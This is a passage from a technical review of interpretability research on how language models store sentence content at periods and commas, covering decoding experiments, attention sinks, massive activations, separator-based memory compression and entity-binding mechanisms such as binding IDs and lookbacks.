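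How well the formula fit depended on the choice of roles, which suggests that its many adjustable numbers don't let it fit just anything. When each word's role in a list was the word before it, there were 301 roles instead of 12, yet the formula did substantially worse. Giving every item the same role removes all information about order. This worked badly for small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, but reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

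The formula could also succeed if each pair had its own memorised vector, so that "dogs as subject" had nothing in common with "dogs as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without certain pairs, so that some nouns, for instance, never appeared in third place. They then tested it on texts with those pairs. If the vectors don't combine words and positions systematically, the best strategy for a text with n new pairs is to place the n leftover words at random, which is right once in n! attempts. For five new pairs, that is 1 in 120.

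In the middle layer of all seven models, the formula did substantially better than this. In the three models used to tune the method, it was right in 86% to 90% of texts with five new pairs. Without a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs, it was right in none of those texts. At the output of the first layer, it did no better than chance in some models. The words can be recovered there, but the vectors may not combine them with positions in the same systematic way.

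### Word order and syntax at the period

In a simple sentence the subject is always the second word, so the roles "subject" and "second word" are identical. They can differ in complex sentences, and for these McCoy and colleagues compared two sets of roles. Linear roles give a word's distance from the beginning and end of the sentence. Syntactic roles give its grammatical path to the main verb, so "polite" in the example above is an adjective of the subject of "avoided".

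The linear roles consistently fitted better. The researchers suspected this was because the decoder's task was to write the words in order, so they trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. The linear roles still fitted better. The researchers conclude that the vector at a period mainly encodes the order of the words.

This is compatible with the evidence that Pythia-70M uses features for subjects and objects to predict the next word, because those features were active in the middle of a sentence, where the next word depended on the grammar. After a period, the sentence is complete and its grammar matters less for what follows.

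The test is also a limited measure of syntax. A small set of templates generated all the sentences, so a decoder that has the word order can derive the grammar itself. And a few syntactic features could have a large effect on the model while making up only a small part of the vector.

A later experiment by the same group found syntax at work in GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters. They asked the model to put sentences into the passive or into the present tense, and used the formula to move an adjective within the model's vectors. Two of these edits should have the following effects on the model's output:

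| Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|
| "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian." | "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian." |
| "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian." | "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian." |

In both rows, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If the vectors recorded only order, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. Edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the kind of sentence they were made for. On the wrong kind, they succeeded at most 7% of the time for sentences with prepositional phrases like these. For sentences with relative clauses, the difference was less clear, and in one case the wrong edit worked 61% of the time.

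McCoy and colleagues suggest that syntax may be stored at tokens other than the period, which would reconcile the two results. The tasks could also explain the difference. GPT-OSS received its instructions before the sentence, so a grammatical task could affect how it processed the sentence. In the period experiments, nothing in the input indicated that grammar would matter.

### What a decoder can extract and what the model uses

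A decoder's success is weak evidence that a model has learned to store sentences at periods. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard left-to-right transformer with randomly initialized parameters, the probability that two different texts produce the same final-layer vector at their last token is zero. Training doesn't change this. In principle, the vector at a period therefore identifies all the text before it, even in an untrained model.

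The proof doesn't show that the information is easy to extract, since the vectors for two texts might differ only slightly. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method needs the vectors at all positions. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one produces the right vector, then does the same for each later token. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, also starts from the vectors at all positions. It treats computing the text as the hard part, because the proof already guarantees that only one text matches.

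McCoy and colleagues' decoders show more than this, because they recover new sentences from one vector. But the group also found that a decoder can succeed when the vectors come from an untrained network. They built two networks that turn a list of letters into a vector, left both at their random starting values, and trained only the decoders. All the decoders copied the lists with over 99% accuracy. A useful control for the period experiments would be to train the same decoders on the vectors at periods in a language model with random parameters. If they did almost as well, the sentences would be recoverable mainly because of how transformers are built.

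For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder rebuilt 71% from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the period's vector follows the format imperfectly and that the formula's vector is a cleaner version of it. They may be right, but the formula is given the correct words, so it restores any word the model's vector has lost. The 71% is therefore the better estimate of what the decoder can recover from the model.

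**Changing one word.** Because the format is a sum, a researcher can replace a word by subtracting one term and adding another. To change the subject from "spy" to "astronaut", the edit is

v′ = v − W(spy ⊗ subject) + W(astronaut ⊗ subject)

McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the vectors at periods, and the decoder usually produced the text with the new word. This supports the proposed format, but the language model never used the edited vector in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that the model reads the period in this way.

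The GPT-OSS experiments do test whether the model uses what its vectors contain, because the model itself produced the answers. It worked on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of grammatical change. The experiments replaced the model's vectors with the formula's output in every layer, at every token that could differ between problems. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

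They then edited single parts of the problems. Changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject worked 89.2% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

For these edits, the researchers assumed that each token also carries information about all the tokens before it, so to replace "spy" they edited the vectors at "spy", at every later word and at the period. When they repeated the experiment and edited only the word itself, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less often.

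GPT-OSS therefore seems to get a word's identity mostly from the word's own position, though later vectors may contain copies of it. Information about how the words fit together is spread over several positions. The period may be one of them, but none of these edits changed the period alone. The model also had little need for a summary in these tasks, because the relevant words were only a short distance back.

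### Which tokens hold the most context

If periods were special because sentences end there, the words inside a sentence should hold less context. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared all kinds of tokens in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Like McCoy and colleagues, they trained a network to rebuild the earlier text from one position. They combined the vectors from all layers at that position into a single vector and gave it to a trainable copy of the language model. The score for token i is

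Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector and w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the network gives the true text a high probability, so the vector reveals a lot about what came before.

On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in all the models, meaning the earlier text was easiest to rebuild from them. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns and adjectives were the hardest to rebuild the text from. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use seemingly minor tokens, such as punctuation and determiners, to collect memory or overall meaning.

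The result for determiners makes it harder to treat punctuation as a special case. A "the" in the middle of a sentence can't summarise the whole sentence, because the rest hasn't appeared yet. The result also suggests that neutral words may carry a good deal of context, so the commas in the sentiment experiments may not have been special.

The low scores could have causes other than storage for later use. The model also uses each token's vector to predict the next token. Many different words can follow "the" or a period, so the model needs a lot of context to choose among them. The token after a noun is often a comma or a common word like "of", which takes less context to predict. A noun's vector also has to represent the noun's own meaning, which may leave less room for anything else. The scores can't separate these explanations, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the scores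 may also depend on the design and training of the rebuilding network.

### Deleting punctuation and function words

The same researchers tested whether these tokens affect a model's performance by deleting them from two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong hides a few relevant facts in long stretches of unrelated text, here up to 4,000 tokens. The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, they removed stop words (common function words such as "the", "and" and "in"). In another, they asked GPT-4o to delete only unnecessary stop words and punctuation. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

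| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Removing punctuation lowered scores by about 1 point on MMLU and 4 points on BABILong, which fits the idea that punctuation helps a model keep track of facts in a long text. Removing stop words lowered both scores more. Removing articles had little effect, and one model's BABILong score rose by 0.1 points, although determiners were among the tokens with the most context. If that context were important for later text, removing articles should have done more harm.

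Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that models store important context in these tokens. But deleting a token can also change the text's meaning. Stop-word lists often include "not", and removing it from "Which statement is not true?" reverses the question. Removing a preposition can obscure where something is. Without periods, sentences run together, and the model has to work out where one ends and the next begins, as in "Mary left the kitchen John took the apple".

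The GPT-4o condition was meant to rule out changes of meaning, but the instructions only partly did so. Even when removing every stop word and punctuation mark would change the meaning, GPT-4o had to remove the ones that contributed least. On BABILong, two of the four models scored lower after this selective deletion than after the deletion of all stop words and punctuation (31.2% instead of 31.4% for Mistral 7B, and 30.8% instead of 32.2% for Qwen 2.5). If the losses came only from the loss of tokens that store information, deleting more of these tokens should have done more damage. GPT-4o may have made other changes while rewriting the long texts, or text with irregular gaps may be harder for a model than text with no function words at all.

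Unfamiliar input could explain much of the rest. Models learn almost entirely from text with normal grammar and punctuation, so they may handle stripped text badly even if the missing tokens never stored anything. Training the models further on stripped text would help test this. If their accuracy returned to normal, they either didn't need those tokens for storage or had learned to use others instead. Another test would be to use mean ablation on the punctuation marks, which would remove the information specific to each sentence there but leave the text intact.

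## Whether punctuation stores content or only attracts attention

Language models often attend more to periods and commas than to the words around them, possibly because those marks store sentence summaries. But models also attend heavily to the first token of a text, which has no earlier text to summarise. Periods may attract attention for the same reason the first token does, without storing any content that the model uses.

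### Attention with nothing to copy

Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Its output then stays small only if most of the weight falls on a position that contributes very little. Each position contributes its weight times its value vector, the xⱼ · W in the formula for a head's output. In this example, the first token has a short value vector and a later word has a long one:

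| Position | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| Later word | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) |

The word has a ninth of the first token's attention weight but adds more than four times as much to the output. If the first token were missing, the word's weight would rise to 1, and it would add ten times as much to the output as it does now. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a token stores content.

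In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first token is an attention sink by counting the heads that give it more than 30% of their attention on average. These made up 99% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 77% in GPT-2 XL. With random tokens instead of real text, the shares were still 91% and 70%. In Llama 3, the first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens, as in the example.

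To find the cause, they trained small models that differed only in how attention works:

| Version of attention | Heads with a sink at the first token | Prediction error (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Extra slot with a value vector fixed at zero | 0% (73.3% at the extra slot) | 3.72 |
| Weights that need not add up to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| The same kind of weights, rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |

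The extra slot received heavy attention although it added nothing to the output, and the model predicted text just as well. Attention sinks almost disappeared when the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, but they were common again in the model with rescaled weights. In models with one billion parameters, dropping the requirement reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, with slightly worse predictions (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07).

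*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head uses the start-of-text marker, a token that many models place before every text, as a sink. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head barely changes the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

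They argue that sinks usefully limit how much information mixes between tokens. If every head copied freely in every layer, the vectors at different positions would become more and more alike. To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Those vectors changed much more when the text had no start-of-text marker. Sinks may therefore help a model keep the content of different sentences apart, which it would also need to do to store a summary at each period.

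Sinks are stronger in the larger Llama 3.1 models. In the model with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the marker at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of heads in the model with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the largest model's attention goes to the marker, but they measured the share of heads, which implies only that the marker receives at least about 62% of the attention (0.78 × 0.8).

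### Very large numbers at some periods

Gu and colleagues studied the first token and left periods and line breaks to future work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined punctuation in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few numbers in a model's vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These "massive activations" occur in the same few places within the vector and only at certain tokens, and attention in later layers concentrates on those tokens.

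| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| The first token and the first period or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| The first token, punctuation marks, and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations in the layer where they first appear, two at the first token and two at the first period or line break. Setting them to zero in that layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy almost unchanged (68.94% instead of 68.95%). The model needs these activations, but they carry no information about the particular text.

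Sun and colleagues suggest that models can keep such constants in punctuation with little loss because punctuation carries little meaning. Their experiment changed two numbers in the period's vector and left thousands of others unchanged, so it doesn't show that the period stores nothing else.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the related finding that tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector at every later position. This fits the idea that they supply a constant, but a period that passed the same summary to every later position would also have this effect. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the added vector changes between texts.

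In some models, the first period takes over the role of the start-of-text marker. *House of Cards* (2024) describes this in Mistral-7B. Without a marker, massive activations appeared at the first period and not at the first token. With a marker at the beginning, they appeared at the marker instead of at the period. With the marker after the period, both tokens had them. So in the same sentence, the period had massive activations only when no marker came before it.

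These findings also affect how we should interpret the ablation experiments. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the first period removes two of the constants, which might cause the model to fail even if the period held no content. This can't explain why removing periods makes GPT-2 fail, because its massive activations occur only at the first token. However, the test of whether punctuation is sufficient zeroes all the non-punctuation tokens, including the first. In some layers, GPT-2 may have failed that test because it lost its main sink, even if the periods still held the facts.

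### Observations that separate the two accounts

Much of the evidence about punctuation fits both accounts. The table compares what each one predicts.

| Observation or test | If the model uses content stored at the period | If the period is only a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the period | Heavy | Heavy |
| Setting the period's vector to zero | The model may fail | The model may fail |
| Deleting punctuation from the text | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy may fall |
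| Replacing the period's vector with that of an average period | Answers about the sentence get worse | Answers stay the same |
| Inserting the period's vector from another sentence | The answer fits the other sentence | The answer stays the same |
| The period's value vectors | Different for each sentence | Short, or the same for every sentence |

Three experiments support the view that punctuation stores content: the swap at the first period in GPT-2 small, the average-comma test on film reviews, and the comma swaps with fixed attention weights. Marks and Tegmark's evidence about truth comes from LLaMA-2-13B, where the massive activations are limited to the first token. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that punctuation reveals a lot about earlier text, which fits both accounts.

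A single period can both store content and attract attention. Its vector can contain a few very large constants, called massive activations, and still hold content in its other numbers. Because each head copies a different part of the vector, one head could use the period as an attention sink while another copies the stored content. The two roles may also be divided between periods. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first period has massive activations, so any content at later periods would be stored in vectors without them.

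### Keeping the separators and discarding the rest

Work on saving memory provides a more practical test. A model generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, so memory use grows with every token. If punctuation marks store the information needed to generate later text, the model should be able to discard the keys and values of most other tokens.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, observed that Llama 3 attends heavily to punctuation and inferred that the marks contain compressed information about the text before them. Attention alone doesn't justify this inference, but they also ran experiments that restricted attention. In SepLLM, each token can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, the most recent tokens, and all separators in between. The nine kinds of separator include periods, commas, tabs and line breaks.

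The main test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct without extra training. GSM8K consists of math word problems, and each prompt contained eight worked examples. MMLU is the multiple-choice test described earlier. All restricted versions kept the first three tokens.

| Tokens kept | GSM8K accuracy | Memory used | MMLU accuracy | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
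| Last 256 and all separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |
| Last 256 | 69.7% | 26% | 62.1% | 38% |
| Last 380 | 70.9% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |
| Last 256 and every fourth earlier token | 72.7% | 49% | 62.9% | 53% |

With separators, the model lost about one percentage point or less. Using the same memory for extra recent tokens or for tokens at regular intervals worked worse, so the advantage doesn't come just from keeping more tokens. The choice of separators also mattered. With four kinds of separator instead of nine, GSM8K accuracy was still 76.7%. With two kinds it fell to 70.7%, although memory use dropped only from 38% to 36%.

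The compression is weaker than the term "separator" suggests. On GSM8K, the last 256 tokens and the first three use 26% of the memory, so the full text averages roughly 1,000 tokens. The separators use another 21%, which means they make up about 29% of the other tokens. Each separator therefore stands for only two or three discarded tokens on average, far fewer than a sentence.

The recent window probably also contains the entire problem the model is solving, because most GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long. If so, the discarded words come mainly from the worked examples, which show the model how to set out an answer. A model can use such examples without retaining the numbers in them. The results may also depend partly on attention sinks, because removing the separators forces attention onto other tokens. Keeping the first three tokens should reduce this effect but may not eliminate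 it.

A stricter test hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM usually found the sentence, even though most of its layers had discarded the words. In the Llama 3 version, the first two and last two layers had full attention, and the others kept the last 2,048 tokens. The model's success doesn't show that the separators had stored the hidden words, because it could still read them directly in those four layers.

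Chen and colleagues also trained models under these restrictions. The effect is clearest on LAMBADA, a task in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. A 160-million-parameter Pythia with full attention got 33.3% right. A version limited to separators and the last 64 tokens got 29.0%, and one without the separators got 26.7%. Widening the window to 128 tokens raised the version with separators to 33.2%. These models had to learn to pass distant information through separators, so the results show that a transformer can do this, but not that ordinary training leads to it.

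### Exact wording and general meaning

Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, went further by allowing no window of recent words outside the current sentence. They added one to eight new "gist" tokens after the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. An ordinary word can attend to earlier words in its own sentence but only to the gist tokens of previous sentences, so anything the model needs from an earlier sentence must pass through that sentence's gist tokens.

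The researchers further trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on about 4 billion tokens, with the usual next-token objective. The table gives scores after the second of three training stages. In the recall task, the model has to return a specific item from the text, and in the task on learning from examples, it has to infer how to label new questions.

| Gist tokens per sentence | Recall | Answering questions about long documents | Learning from examples | Citing sources |
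|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all words visible | 100.0 | 37.3 | 68.2 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 36.5 | 28.2 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 67.4 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 69.6 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 95.0 | 34.5 | 63.0 | 22.4 |

With one gist token per sentence, the model lost almost all ability to recall specific items, but its score on questions about long documents barely changed. A single vector seems to have preserved enough of a sentence's general meaning to answer many questions, but not its exact wording. With eight gist tokens per sentence, recall was nearly back to normal, but the recall texts then had one gist token for every 2.2 ordinary tokens, so the model was no longer compressing them very much.

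Other results make this contrast less clear. After the third training stage, the model with one gist token scored 3 on recall and 33.9 on long documents, so the loss on documents was 3.4 points instead of 0.8. More gist tokens didn't steadily improve the document scores at either stage, and each score comes from only 100 examples. The original model's document score was also low, at 37.3. If it answered some questions from general knowledge, compression wouldn't affect those answers, whatever the gist tokens contained.

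The other two tasks don't fit a simple division between meaning and wording. Learning from examples needed two tokens per sentence, perhaps because the model must keep each question linked to its label. The citation score stayed below the original even with eight tokens.

Vector size probably isn't what limits recall. Tarasov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kuratov and others in which a single vector held enough information for an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. Kuratov and others searched for a suitable vector for each text, whereas a model has to compute a gist token's vector as it reads. Predicting ordinary text also rarely requires the exact wording of a distant sentence, so training may have done little to make the model preserve it.

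Where a sentence ended affected what the model stored together. In the task on learning from examples, a label such as "label: 4" followed each question, with no period after the label. The model therefore compressed the label into the gist tokens of the next question. Adding a period after each label nearly doubled the score.

These results show what a model can learn when it has no other way to get information from earlier sentences. Tarasov and colleagues also tested the untrained SepLLM method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. Recall fell from 100 to 10, while the score on long documents fell only from 29.3 to 26.7. Ordinary punctuation therefore doesn't seem to preserve exact items in a form the model can use once the original words are removed. The smaller drop on long documents is consistent with punctuation carrying more general information, but the recent tokens that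 SepLLM keeps could also explain part of it.

### Adding markers at sentence boundaries

If boundary tokens are useful places to collect information, adding more of them might help even when the model can still read every word. *Think in Sentences* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes putting an artificial marker after every sentence of a prompt, including its worked examples. The models then used markers in their answers too. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. MATH contains harder mathematics problems, and DROP asks questions that require combining facts from a paragraph.

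| | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +5.5 | +4.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GSM8K | +7.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| MATH | +1.0 | −0.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| DROP | +12.5 | +6.8 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

The two smaller models gained the most, especially on DROP. Liu and colleagues suggest that the markers help a model process the individual facts and relate them to each other.

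Inserting the same number of markers at random places helped a little, but much less than placing them at sentence boundaries. Markers at fixed intervals worked best when spaced 32 to 64 tokens apart, which is close to the usual sentence length, but still not as well as markers after sentences. The form of the marker also mattered. Artificial symbols gave the most reliable gains, while an extra period or line break helped only on some tests. Words such as "and" often lowered accuracy, perhaps because they could also be part of the sentence.

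The markers received much more attention than ordinary punctuation. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model uses them to organise information. But an artificial marker would also make a good attention sink, because it has no meaning of its own to lose. Liu and colleagues didn't change the markers' vectors to test whether the answers depended on them, and they suggest causal analysis as future work.

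Markers could also help by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on ordinary text, on text with sentence markers, or on text with ten "pause" tokens unrelated to sentence boundaries.

| Test | Ordinary text | Sentence markers | Pause tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 60.1% | 56.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 34.3% | 40.7% | 35.7% |
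| GSM8K | 72.5% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| MATH | 30.9% | 31.6% | 33.5% |
| DROP | 48.5% | 54.3% | 56.0% |

Sentence markers did better on the two tests of general knowledge, but pause tokens did slightly better on mathematics and on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Of these tests, DROP most requires a model to combine facts from different sentences. Extra computation could therefore explain much of the markers' gain on DROP, without any storage at sentence boundaries.

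## How facts about people and objects are found again in earlier sentences

A model that can still attend to every earlier word can leave each fact at the words that state it and fetch it when a question requires it, so it doesn't need a summary at the period. This is the first of the three arrangements in the Harry example. It works only if the model also stores which words belong together. Given "Ann has the key. Bob has the map. Who has the map?", a model that had stored only which words occurred could not choose between Ann and Bob. Researchers call the problem of keeping track of these pairings the binding problem.

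### From the question back to the name

In the second sentence, the answer "Bob" comes before "map", the word that the question repeats. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) propose in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models answer such questions with a pointer, a pattern of numbers that lets an attention head find a particular earlier token.

| Step | From | To | What a head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bob" | The first "map" | A pointer to "Bob" |
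| 2 | The first "map" | "map" in the question | The pointer |
| 3 | "map" in the question | The question mark | The pointer |
| 4 | "Bob" | The question mark | The name |

In step 2, a head at the question's "map" attends to the earlier "map" because the words match. In step 4, the pointer supplies the query, and the vector at "Bob" has the matching key. The name itself moves only in this last step. None of the steps uses either period. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the procedure takes at least four layers. Pythia-70M has six, which is enough in principle.

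A model can answer "What does Bob have?" by a shorter route. Because "map" comes after "Bob", the vector at "map" can already contain a mark that ties it to Bob, and a head at the question mark can attend to the object with that mark. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism and the pointer route the reflexive mechanism. The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who has the map?", since the vector at "Bob" can't contain information about "map", which comes later. A positional mechanism could answer either question. It would mark "Bob" and "map" as members of the second pair, identify that pair from the question, and fetch the other member.

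The researchers tested for pointers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 using statements of the form "The toy is in box B, and the medicine is in box A". They blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and to the token right after that. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%, while blocking attention to the other item in the same statement had no effect. The token right after the box's letter was a punctuation mark, so some of the pointer information may have been stored there.

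### Binding identifiers

The first detailed evidence for such marks came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of the two people lives in. They propose that the vector at each country is a sum:

vector at country k = content of the country + mark of pair k

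The vector at each name has the same form, and its mark matches the one at that person's country. Feng and Steinhardt call these marks binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose mark matches the one at "Bob".

If this is right, swapping the marks should make the model match each person with the other's country, even though the text is unchanged. To estimate the difference between the two marks, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancels out the countries. They then added this difference to the vector at the first country and subtracted it from the vector at the second, and did the same for the names. The table gives the share of answers that fit the original text.

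| Marks exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| At the countries | 0% | 3% |
| At the names | 0% | 1% |
| At both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that LLaMA almost always chose the other person's city, since a damaged model choosing between two cities would still be right about half the time. When the researchers swapped the marks at both the names and the countries, the two changes cancelled out.

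Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the two names' positions in the information that attention uses. The answers hardly changed, so the mark is part of the vector, and the model doesn't work it out from the word's location when it reads the question. The mark can still record order, such as "second pair", if earlier layers wrote that into the vector.

The marks work across different kinds of sentences. With three pairs, the researchers replaced the marks in the texts about capitals with marks from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with marks from sentences about food and 71% with marks from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the original marks and 33% for guessing. Marks from "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%. That sentence has a single period for all its pairs, so a pair doesn't need its own sentence to receive a mark.

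### Heads that find an object in a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that carry out such a search in Llama-7B. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". The circuit has 72 heads in four groups:

- Heads at the box's first mention collect information about the statement it belongs to.
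- Heads at the box's letter in the question retrieve the position of the right object in the list.
- Heads at the last token copy that position from the letter.
- Other heads at the last token use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

The circuit answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, when every other head's output was replaced with its average. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored 0%. The test left all the feed-forward blocks intact, so it shows only that the other heads are unnecessary.

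To find out what the heads carry, the researchers inserted their outputs from a prompt with different boxes and objects. If that prompt asked about the third box, heads in the two middle groups made the model name the third object in its own list. About 70% of the heads in each of these two groups were therefore passing on a position in the list. The last group fetched the object from the object's own token, not from the box's letter, which is good evidence that the object's identity stayed at that token until then.

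Two further versions of the model were trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and the other by adjusting all the parameters, and reached 82%. In these versions, the original 72 heads alone still reached 72% to 73%, and their functions had not changed, so full training doesn't always create a new mechanism. It could still have created one in GPT-2 small on RuleTaker, because that model was trained on the same task that the researchers later tested.

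### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

A model sometimes needs two such searches in a row. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to state what Carla believes the cup contains. The study covered Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), Llama 3 (70 billion) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion).

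The researchers call the pattern they found a lookback. The model makes two copies of a mark. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the information to be fetched (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model will need that information. A head that matches the pointer with the address then copies the payload. In the story, the marks for Carla and the cup lead to the mark for "second drink", and that mark leads to the word "coffee".

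One of the interchange interventions tests whether the vector contains the word itself or only a pointer to it. In the source story, Carla acts first and pours tea. The researchers took the vector at the last token of this prompt, a colon after "Answer", and inserted it into the original run. If the vector contained the word, the answer should become "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the original story. In the 70-billion-parameter model, swaps in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". "Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, so an accidental match or general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

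The address is stored in the vector at the word for the drink. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, then inserted each drink's vector from the reversed story into the original story at the same word. The word "beer" was unchanged, but its vector now carried the marks of the second character and container. Inserting the vectors between layers 33 and 38 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

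The vector at "coffee" therefore contains marks for Carla and the cup as well as the drink. The whole statement is available at "coffee" because it is the last word before the period. The vector resembles a summary of the sentence, but the model still has to use a mark to look up some of the content.

### Lists of twenty groups

Most of these experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested up to 20 groups of items in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed swaps so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In a shortened example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

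The researchers inserted the source's vector at the last token, just before the model fetches the answer. After this swap, the positional mechanism leads to "jam", which is in the second pair of the original. The lexical mechanism leads to "ale", which Ann loves in the original. The reflexive mechanism leads to "pie", the token that the source's pointer identifies. If the model still answers "tea", the swap had no effect.

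In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the mark for "tenth" were hard to tell from those for "ninth" and "eleventh". Feng and Steinhardt had found that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA similarly confused two pairs when their marks were close together.

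The other two mechanisms are more precise and matter most in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1[i = l] + w₃ · 1[i = r]

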